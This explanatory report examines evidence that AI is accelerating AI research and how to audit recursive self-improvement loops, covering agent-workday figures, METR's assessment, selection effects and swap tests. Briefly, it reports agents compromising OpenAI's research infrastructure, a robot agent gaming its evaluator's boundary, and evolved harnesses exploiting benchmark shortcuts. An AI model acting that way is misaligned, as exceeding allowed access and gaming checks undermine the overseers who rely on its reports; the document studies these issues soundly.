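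By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. The figure counts running time regardless of what the agent achieves, so it rises when an agent spends a night on an experiment that nobody uses and falls when a faster agent does the same job in half the time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

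OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August 2026. But the company's supply of computing power also grew a great deal, and OpenAI does not separate the two causes.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into kinds of research work, from deciding what to do to reporting the results. Output of every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the total. According to an automated classifier, agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty. Yet people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier's results exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

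People at OpenAI also stopped parts of the loop that summer. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra further, and over the following week the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. The restriction therefore changed which models the laboratory was improving much more than how much computing power it used to improve them.

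### Whether progress has become faster

All of these figures describe the work that goes into research, but METR tried to measure its output. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

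METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

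METR is confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. Researchers told METR that Claude mostly speeds up their work as an assistant and seldom contributes on its own.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher because it added new models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate is still unsettled, since a few new data points moved it this much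 in about six weeks.

The card and METR's central estimate don't necessarily conflict, because the card concerns only the part of the speed-up that AI caused. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range, so AI could still have doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

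METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the report's public version understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

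The exact size of the acceleration is doubtful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI has improved most. METR also warns that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If the normal pace was 25 per cent higher than in those months, an acceleration factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

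Even with those redactions, METR's assessment is much better evidence than a company's own count of lines or hours. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research came from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR's researchers saw the internal data and reached their own conclusions, although Anthropic had invited them.

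The assessment also shows that individual and company-wide figures can differ widely. In informal polls in October, employees said that Anthropic's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Still, the employees' estimate could be compatible with the company-wide figure of 1.9. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and does not speed up the other half, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8.

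### Share of work and improver gain

AI's share of the work in a laboratory can rise without making the laboratory any better at improving models. Suppose that researchers work 100 hours a week and find one useful change to the training recipe each week. The laboratory then adds agents that work 900 hours a week, which brings AI's share of the hours to 90 per cent, but it still finds only one useful change a week. Conversely, a model that suggests one excellent experiment a month might double the laboratory's progress while doing less than 1 per cent of the work.

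The share of work led by AI also cannot exceed 100%, so once AI leads all the work, an index of that share will stop rising no matter how much better the models become at research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on research questions that human researchers had already studied. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Measured by engineering work, AI's share would have been very high, but a laboratory that kept only what those researchers accepted would have kept nothing. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and people may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. But the agents failed to produce results that experts thought worth keeping, which laboratories still rely on people to do.

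An acceleration figure comes closer to improver gain because it measures results. But METR's figure compares two periods, and much besides the models changed between them. The laboratory may have hired better researchers or bought more computers for experiments. To isolate the models' contribution, the laboratory would have to run the old and new models as research assistants at the same time.

A laboratory could measure the improver gain by randomly assigning 40 research teams, half to work with last year's model and half with this year's. All would start from the same training recipe and have six weeks and the same computing budget to improve it. The laboratory would then use each team's recipe to train a model of a fixed size, and independent graders would test those models on held-out tasks. If the teams with the older model raised the score by two points on average and the teams with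 the newer one raised it by three, the improver gain would be one point, and the newer model would have made the improver 1.5 times as productive. The laboratory would probably have to use small models to afford 40 training runs, so the winning recipes might fail at full size, as the supervision method did at Anthropic.

That experiment would still not show where the newer model's advantage came from. If the laboratory improved the model mainly by spending more on chips, the model is a better improver, but earlier models did little to produce it. The loop is recursive only if some of the advantage came from changes that earlier models helped to find and the laboratory kept.

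Economists can state the same requirement with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and Burtsev notes that this condition has a threshold of 1, like the reproduction number R_AI. Suppose, in a simplified loop with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in a laboratory's models makes its research 0.5 per cent more productive, and that each 1 per cent of extra research productivity makes the next models 1.2 per cent better. One pass through the loop turns 1 per cent into 0.6 per cent, so the effect fades. If the first elasticity rose to 0.9, the loop would return 1.08 per cent and the effect would grow, although AI could lead 26 per cent of the work in either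 case.

Estimating such numbers requires a measure of progress that means the same thing each year. Burtsev proposes fixing a set of research tasks and a required quality, then recording the lowest cost of completing them, with the prices of labour and computing held constant. Progress is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls. If the cost of a task drops from $1,000 to $500 in one year, progress is ln 2, or 0.69. If it drops from $500 to $125 the next year, progress is ln 4, or 1.39, so the pace has doubled. Agents that run longer without finishing more tasks would worsen this measure but raise a count of agent-workdays. Burtsev adds that a laboratory would have to follow several development cycles, estimating in each how much improved models raise research productivity and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

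## Evidence that the final system is better

Most published improvement loops are much smaller than a laboratory's, so their results should be easier to test. A typical paper starts with an agent that solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks, runs a loop for several rounds and ends with an agent that solves 50 per cent. Researchers may conclude that the last agent is better than the first, that the gains built up from round toround, or that rerunning the loop would produce a gain again. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* sets out a different test for each of these claims, because any of them can be true while the others are false. The separate claim that the improver has become better needs a swap test.

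### What each claim needs

To show that the final system is better, a study has to audit both the starting and final systems with the same budget per task. A long list of accepted changes does not show this, because a loop can accept changes that do nothing.

To show that gains accumulated, the study has to audit each version it kept, using the same tasks each time. An audit of only the last version would give the same result whether the loop gained two points in each of five rounds or ten points in the first round and nothing afterwards.

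Showing that the gain is repeatable requires rerunning the whole loop from the start, auditing each result and reporting how much the results vary. Testing the finished agent five times only measures how much that agent's score varies, and another run of the loop might have produced a different agent.

These invented audit scores show how the claims can come apart:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
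|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A, first run | 40 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Loop A, second run | 40 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| Loop B, first run | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 |
| Loop B, second run | 40 | 40 | 39 | 40 |

Loop A produced a better agent both times, but its gains didn't accumulate. Loop B's gains accumulated in one run but did not recur.

Authors often also credit the gain to the loop itself. To support that claim, they need to know what the same amount of computation would have achieved without the loop, for example if the starting agent had made several attempts at each task.

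### The best of many noisy scores

As the coding agent's 20 useless changes showed, a loop can record a gain that comes entirely from luck. To estimate the likely size of such a gain, suppose that a loop scores a starting agent and then 99 proposals, none of which changes true performance. Each score is the true performance plus a random error, and the loop keeps a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version.

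The current version always has the highest score so far. The loop therefore accepts the tenth proposal only if it outscores the starting agent and all nine earlier proposals. Each of those 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/11. In general, the loop accepts proposal i with probability 1/(i + 1), and the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

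About half of these acceptances fall within the first ten proposals, so the record looks like that of a loop that progressed quickly at first and then slowed as improvements became harder to find.

If all 100 versions of an agent have the same true performance, the final version is simply the one with the highest score. When the errors in those scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. The starting agent's error averages zero, so the expected gain in score is also 2.51 standard deviations. For an agent that fixes 40 per cent of bugs, the standard deviation on a test of 270 bugs is roughly three percentage points, which makes the expected gain about 7.5 points. Its developers would report a rise from 40 to 47.5 per cent after about four accepted changes, while its true performance stayed at 40 per cent.

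The false gain grows with the number of candidates, though ever more slowly:

| Useless proposals | Accepted on average | Average false gain, if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 5.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.7 points |

For a given number of proposals, the expected false gain does not depend on the number of rounds. A loop that tests 99 proposals in one round and keeps the best has the same expected false gain as a loop that tests one proposal in each of 99 rounds.

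The calculation assumes that no proposal helps or harms, and that the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. The figure of 2.51 also requires that distribution to be normal. The expected gain in an audit of the final version is then zero, provided that the audit's own errors average zero for whichever version the loop selects.

Real loops don't meet all these conditions. Versions that attempt the same bugs share part of their error, since an easy set of bugs raises every score. If half of the variance is common to all versions, the false gain falls from 7.5 points to 5.3 (2.51 × 3 × √0.5), and if all of it is common, the loop accepts nothing. Requiring a new version to win by a minimum margin also reduces the false gain. Some proposed changes may also improve the system. A reported gain can therefore be compared with 7.5 points, but the comparison doesn't show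 how much of that gain is false.

A team can estimate the false gain in its own loop by running a null control, in which the feedback is shuffled or the proposals can't help. If the control gains six points and the real loop gains ten, about four points still need an explanation. The team could also score promising candidates several times before accepting them.

The selection effect appeared in Athanor, a system that automates research on training language models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and 19 of them had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. Without a selection effect, that should have happened for about half of them.

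### A census of 114 studies

Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, who wrote that paper, also counted how often researchers run these tests. They searched a large preprint archive for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the start of September, and kept the 114 that ran an actual loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Their main results cover the 90 of these whose authors call their own loop recursive self-improvement.

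Of the 90 studies, 81 report some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop, but only 54 (60 per cent of the 90) clearly used tasks that had played no part in any selection. Of the other 27, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to choose something, such as which version to report, five used held-out tasks for only part of the main result, and eight didn't explain how the evaluation tasks were related to those that guided the loop.

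Evidence about the loop itself is scarcer. Half of the 90 studies claim that gains accumulate, and 60 per cent of those audit several rounds or checkpoints. Only 22 per cent of all 90 studies audit two or more reruns. Long running times are probably one reason, since a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks. Most studies compare their system with an alternative, but only 37 per cent give the alternative a matching budget.

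An AI assistant did the first round of coding, reading each paper and recording what it reported. To check this, a person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the disagreements to clarify their rules and recode the affected items in every study. A third reader, who didn't know which original answers were the assistant's, then settled the disagreements and sided with the person 174 times, so the assistant had been wrong on about 19 per cent of the 900 entries. Nobody individually checked most of the entries outside the sample.

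The table compares the census with the human-checked sample. One of the 30 studies turned out to be ineligible, and in seven of the remaining 29, the study's own loop isn't called recursive self-improvement.

| What the study reports | The 90 studies | The 29 sampled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Test on tasks unused for selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Two or more audited reruns | 22% | 14% |
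| Comparison with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Null control | 19% | 28% |
| Claims broader than the tasks tested | 30% | 55% |

The 60 per cent figure is probably too high. Of the 22 sampled studies that call their loops recursive self-improvement, 45 per cent tested the final system on unused tasks, and 14 per cent audited reruns to check whether the loop works twice. The sample is small, but it supports the finding that the first kind of check is more common.

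These counts cover only what authors report, so a missing test doesn't mean the system failed it. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore applied the same questions to 20 well-known systems, most of which their search had not covered, and found similar gaps. Nine had been tested on previously unused tasks, five had audited reruns and four had matched the budget.

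### When development and audit scores disagree

Twenty-four of the 114 studies report gains that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. This proportion is not a failure rate, because most of the 90 main studies don't report their scores in a form that would show whether their gains carried over.

The loop in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolved a coding agent on 60 Polyglot tasks and raised its accuracy on them from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The researchers then froze the agent's harness and tested it on two other benchmarks. It gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, about a quarter to a third of the original 42.4-point gain. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because some benchmarks leave more room for improvement than others. The smaller gains still support the claim that the final agent is better. By contrast, a harness that the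 researchers evolved with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

*RRSI* (2026) compares several ways to evolve a harness and shows that development scores can rank the results badly. Its proposed method restricts which changes the loop suggests and which it keeps, favouring those that should help beyond the current tasks. Without these restrictions, the loop reached the highest development score of any method, 92.8, but its harness averaged 40.3 on other kinds of tasks, within a point of the starting harness. With the restrictions, the evolved harnesses did better on held-out tasks and on other benchmarks, and needed less computation to run.

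A loop's gains can also shrink from round to round. ECG-RSI, which improves a model that reads electrocardiograms, cut the model's error rate on development cases from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gains in successive rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. The final model was better than the first, but about four-fifths of the outside gain came from round one.

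The robot in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) never completed its target task in 123 rounds, even though the self-improvement loop kept accepting improvements. In each round, the robot attempted its tasks and an automatic evaluator judged every step. A coding agent then examined camera images of the failures and proposed a fix, either new code or a request for another model. The loop accepted a change only after testing it with replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task.

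Those checks protect well against luck, so the problem probably had another cause. At least one test measured the wrong thing. The evaluator for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on it, so passing the test more often did not bring the robot closer to finishing the task.

The loop made some useful discoveries in its first 36 rounds, mostly after people had corrected the evaluator. Once the evaluator could report that no camera had a view of the target, the agent asked for a model that would choose better viewpoints. It also found that its route planner had marked the robot's starting position as occupied. But only people could change the evaluator, and they repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

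### Spending the same computation on more attempts

Even a real gain may not justify running the loop if the original agent could have done as well with more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared improving an agent's harness with giving the agent more attempts. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and gave each method a budget of five attempts per task. Two methods left the harness alone, and the agent either made five separate attempts or repeatedly revised one answer. The other two were harness evolution, which produced one harness for all the tasks, and a method that revised the harness separately for each task.

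The researchers ran the comparison both with and without access to the tests that check each task. With the tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Without them, the agent had to choose an answer itself or submit its latest one. These are the average scores for three language models:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
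| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution did worse than both simpler methods in each setting. With the tests, it appears to have raised the score from 67.6 to 79.0 per cent, but single attempts averaged only 69.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from having five chances to pass.

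A team pays to improve a harness once and can then use it on every later task, while making five attempts costs more every time. This is a good reason to prefer the evolved harness only if it also improves results on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing a version with another ten and running it on the remaining 34. The three models' average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2 per cent both before and after the harness was evolved. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4 and the third stayed the same.

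The result doesn't rule out larger gains from a longer search. The search ran for only five rounds, and 34 tasks are too few to reveal a small improvement. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models produced better harnesses when their budgets rose from 24 to 48 hours. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench is a poor benchmark for finding gains, because agents already do well on it with little more than a way to run commands.

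Agents that could revise their memory, skills and tools during play did clearly better in unfamiliar games, where they had to work out the rules as they went. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could make these revisions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same budget of 2,000 actions. The agents wrote tools for themselves, including one that compared successive images of the game. On a separate set of five long computer games, the average gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

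The objection about extra attempts doesn't undermine those gains, but they support a narrower claim. Each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, and the researchers didn't test whether the adapted harness helped with other games.

### Separating overfitting from computation

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a harness's gain into parts. They give the starting harness as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, to see how much of the gain they can reproduce with computation alone. They also remove any shortcuts they find in the evolved harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark. An AI agent searches for these shortcuts, and a person checks its proposals.

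Suppose a score rises from 40 to 60. If the starting harness reaches 46 when given the extra computation, that computation accounts for six of the 20 points. If the evolved harness falls to 50 without its shortcuts, overfitting accounts for another ten. General improvement accounts for at most the remaining four, because the search for shortcuts may have missed some.

Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of language model, benchmark and improvement method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain on average and extra computation for 14 per cent, so general improvement accounted for at most 32 per cent.

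They also found that held-out tasks can share accidental patterns with the tasks that guided the loop. LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for development, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times, and all three improvement methods learned to choose it. The held-out questions had the same pattern. One small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60 per cent on the held-out questions was therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

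In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one evolved harness solved every development task without calling its language model. It had grown from 66 to 503 lines of fixed rules about where objects are usually found and what to do with them. The evolved harnesses also did almost perfectly on held-out games. Such a harness is better if the goal is to solve ALFWorld, but its rules may be useless in a household that the benchmark doesn't describe.

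The gain that remains after accounting for overfitting and extra computation may still not generalize. On SWE-bench, the analysis detected no overfitting and no benefit from extra computation in two harnesses, so it counted their whole gain as a possible general improvement. But both did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

### Gains that survived an audit

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites a controlled study of skill evolution in which 9 of the 11 skills selected on validation tasks also improved performance on the final test.

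*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly strict audit. A language model wrote programs, called skills, for a simulated two-armed robot and repaired them after observing failures. The researchers froze each finished skill before drawing the table layouts on which they would test it, so the model couldn't have adapted the skill to them. The frozen skills they later tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts on further new layouts, with no language model running.

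This is good evidence that the skills work, but weaker evidence that repair made them better. Five of the seven frozen skills came from first drafts that already met their targets. The loop also failed to produce an acceptable skill for three of the seven tasks in 18 attempts. On the hardest task, every attempt produced a skill that succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but had 3 to 16 safety stops, and the standard allowed none.

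To test the value of repair separately, Bai and colleagues compared it with writing a new skill from scratch. Repair did better in all eight comparisons, which would happen once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. Further tests on three campaigns suggested that most of the advantage came from starting with the previous version, and a little from the feedback on its failures. But repair won only five of eight comparisons against the best of several rewrites, when both methods were allowed the same amount of selection. If the methods were equally good, repair would win at least five of eight more than a third of the time.

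## Evidence that the improver itself is better

The language model that wrote and repaired those robot skills had the same weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis in every round, and Bai and colleagues do not claim that it got better at repairing skills. A fixed improver can still produce a better system, and can do so again on a second run. Improver gain is the separate claim that a later improver would beat an earlier one if both were given the same system and budget, and few experiments test it directly.

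### Why a rising score is not enough

SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code, is a typical case. Luo and colleagues report that its best score on a fixed set of 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent in one run of 15 rounds. In each round, the best version so far made the edits, so the editor changed along with the code. Later versions may have been better editors, but the first version might also have reached 53 per cent if it had made every edit itself, or an early change might have made the code easier for any editor to improve.

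*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reduces the problem to a system with two possible states, A and B, which both score zero. In state A the agent might need a complete redesign, while in state B it might have one broken line that stops it from running. Any improver, early or late, gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. Suppose that the loop uses the earlier improver at A and the later one at B:

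| | From state A | From state B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

The later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although the two are equally good from either state. Comparing the improvers only at equal system scores would not remove this error, because states A and B have the same score. If the loop had gone from B to A, the later improver would have appeared worse by 0.7.

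Repeating the run may not help either. In a loop where the agent is its own improver, each state s of the agent comes with one improver, φ(s), so every run shows only g(s, φ(s)), the gain that this improver achieves from that state. To claim improver gain, a researcher also needs to know what gain some other improver would have achieved from s. The paper proves that a loop in which the choice of improver makes no difference could produce exactly the same records, however many runs a researcher collects. Random updates sometimes pair one state with several improvers, which gives some information. Otherwise, the researcher has to test a state with an improver it hasn't been paired with, or assume something about how difficulty varies between states.

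### How a swap test works

A swap test fills in the empty cells. For the coding agent, it would go like this:

1. Save the earlier and the later improver, each with its code, prompts, notes and model.
2. Choose a starting agent and make two identical copies of it.
3. Give each improver one copy and the same budget of tokens, computer time, test results and human help.
4. Let the improvers work separately, and freeze the agent that each one produces.
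5. Audit both agents on held-out bugs.
6. Repeat the whole procedure enough times to see how much the results vary.

The researchers should also decide in advance whether their claim is about one starting agent or an average over several, because the answer may differ.

If the coding agent is its own improver, the old and new versions can each receive a copy of a third agent's folder to edit as an ordinary project. However, the improver has to be completely separate from the work it is given. SwarmRSI, a system that several agents run together, started new tasks either with its accumulated research notes or with none. Two independent readers counted this as a swap test, but the census later reclassified it because the notes carried parts of solutions into the new tasks, so the improver with the notes had a head start as well as more experience.

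### How a frozen-improver comparison differs

Many researchers run a different experiment, comparing a loop that is allowed to revise its improver with one that must keep the original. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ablation made this comparison. Both loops start with the same system, but after the first round they are usually working on different systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the revised improver and the original each add two points to an agent's score in the first round. The revised improver leaves tidy code that any improver can raise by six points in the next round, while the original leaves messy code that any improver can raise by only one. After two rounds, the revised improver's agent has gained eight points and the original's has gained three. A single-round swap test would find no improver gain from any of these starting points, because both improvers add the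 same number of points when they start from the same code.

The five-point advantage is real, and it is relevant to deciding whether to let a loop edit its improver. But the comparison measures how much allowing those edits helps over a whole run, so it can't distinguish an improver that finds better changes from one that happened to reach a system with more room for improvement. A swap test with a longer budget would be closer to the whole-run comparison, because each improver would have to build on its own earlier changes.

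Such differences can be small, as with VERSE, a system that revises both a coding agent's harness and the optimiser that edits it. Luo and colleagues report that it solved 41.05 per cent of held-out tasks when the optimiser could revise itself and had to check its edits by running them, compared with 39.20 per cent with a fixed optimiser and 39.81 per cent with the checks but no self-revision. Self-revision without the checks produced no harness that beat the starting one in validation. Each condition was run only once, so the 1.24-point lead over the checks alone could easily be luck.

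### STOP and Hyperagents

Zelikman and colleagues ran an early swap test with STOP, which they released in 2023. After STOP's program for improving other programs had rewritten itself, they gave the original and revised versions the same tasks, initial solutions and budgets.

With GPT-4, the revised improver did better on held-out tasks and also helped on new kinds of task without further changes. With weaker models it did worse, so the census lists the result as mixed. All of these models are now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence about which current models would succeed. But because only the model differed between runs, it still shows that permission to edit the improver helped only when the model could use it well. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, since the underlying language model never changed.

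Hyperagents, released in March 2026, goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the agent that proposes edits editable too. This agent, called the meta agent, works on a task agent, which in one experiment wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score was 0.372 when the meta agent could improve itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed for the same number of rounds, with five runs each. The difference is fairly large for a frozen-improver comparison.

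The researchers also took agents that had developed on other tasks and set them to work on grading Olympiad-level mathematics, with the meta agent fixed. These transferred agents gained 0.630, while the initial agents gained nothing. The two groups started with different task agents as well as different meta agents, so the result doesn't establish that the improver had learned something general, though it looks very much that way. The transferred task agent may have been in something like state B, a small change away from being a good grader, and the original meta agent might have found that change too. Pairing the transferred meta agent with the initial task agent would have settled the question.

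### MetaRSI

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system that can improve a language-model agent by turning the agent's own attempts into training data, editing its harness, or training its weights. A scheduler decides which of these to do next and can rewrite the instructions that each part uses to diagnose failures. The same language model plays every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger model acting as a teacher.

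MetaRSI changes its improver after a complete series of changes has passed or failed a final test. Another agent reads the record of the series, including the resources each step used and which changes were kept. It then revises the scheduler's instructions, such as when to allocate computation to training and when to stop. This agent can't alter the evaluator or the rule for releasing a new version.

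For the swap test, Tan and colleagues made two copies of one released system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with equal budgets and with test data that neither could see. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that the original improver raised its copy's score by 4.9 points and the updated improver raised its copy's score by 7.2.

Here the later improver gained almost 50% more than the earlier one from an identical start, which is what improver gain means. The 2.3-point difference is convincing only if it is large compared with the variation between runs. In a hypothetical case where each improver's gain has a standard deviation of two points across runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a gap of 2.3 would be unremarkable. With ten runs of each improver, the standard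 deviation of the difference between their average gains would fall to about 0.9, and the same gap would be strong evidence.

The test also covers only one starting system, on coding and science tasks whose answers a program can check. The agent that revised the scheduler stayed fixed throughout. The experiment is therefore evidence of one step of improvement in the improver, but it does not show whether the updated improver would be better at producing the next update.

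### AIDE² and the human-built agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report a swap test in which they found no difference. They work at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, and their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a new version if its solutions score higher on data that the research agent can't see.

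The main run took eight days. The outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence by itself. A loop that tested 99 useless proposals would accept about four by chance on average, and two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four. The results on other benchmarks are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and a weather-forecasting model, none of which had influenced the run. The agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. The weather result is striking because the loop had never seen a problem like it, but it comes from one task with three attempts.

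On a separate set of 38 cases, the researchers checked whether the agents sped up small pieces of code in ways that didn't carry over to real training programs. These false gains fell from 55 per cent of cases for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one. The human-built agent had them in 39 per cent of cases, only about three more cases than the final agent.

Many of the retained changes were sensible. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, while the final one used short summaries, which made typical prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for new attempts. The final agent also divided its attempts among five general strategies instead of always refining the current best solution. At least one retained change, a rule for avoiding solutions with suspiciously lucky scores, did nothing. When the researchers replayed the held-out runs,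 they found that the rule had never altered the agent's choice.

All of this concerns the research agent as the thing being improved. The human-built agent made every proposal in the main run, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted version became the code that the next round edited, but that would also be true if an engineer had made the edits.

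### The AIDE² swap test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether a discovered agent was a better improver than the human-built one. They took the best research agent from the first 50 steps and used it as the system to be improved in two sets of three runs, with 50 steps per run. The discovered agent also ran the outer loop in one set, editing a copy of its own code, while the human-built agent ran the outer loop in the other.

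The average final grade was 0.780 when the discovered agent was the improver and 0.782 when the human-built agent was. The discovered agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, which could mean that the discovered agent was the quicker improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive on both final grade and speed because three runs are too few.

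Three runs may be far too few, by a rough calculation. Suppose that final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, an invented but plausible figure, and that one improver is better by 0.01. An experiment would then need about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The main run covered 100 steps in eight days, so 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 128 days one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost just as much, and Srikanth and colleagues say they stopped at three because of the cost.

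The experiment's second limitation is that its final grades are the same scores the outer loop used to choose its changes, so luck inflates both averages. A full audit would also run each of the six final agents on the outside benchmarks.

The result is therefore compatible with the discovered agent being a somewhat better improver, a somewhat worse one or the same, though it makes a large difference less likely. The agent was not obviously bad at improving other agents. It was a better research agent than the one it started from, but there was no clear sign that it was a better improver than the agent that built it. If improving a research agent is itself a research task, as AIDE² assumes, one might have expected the two abilities to rise together.

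### What the census found

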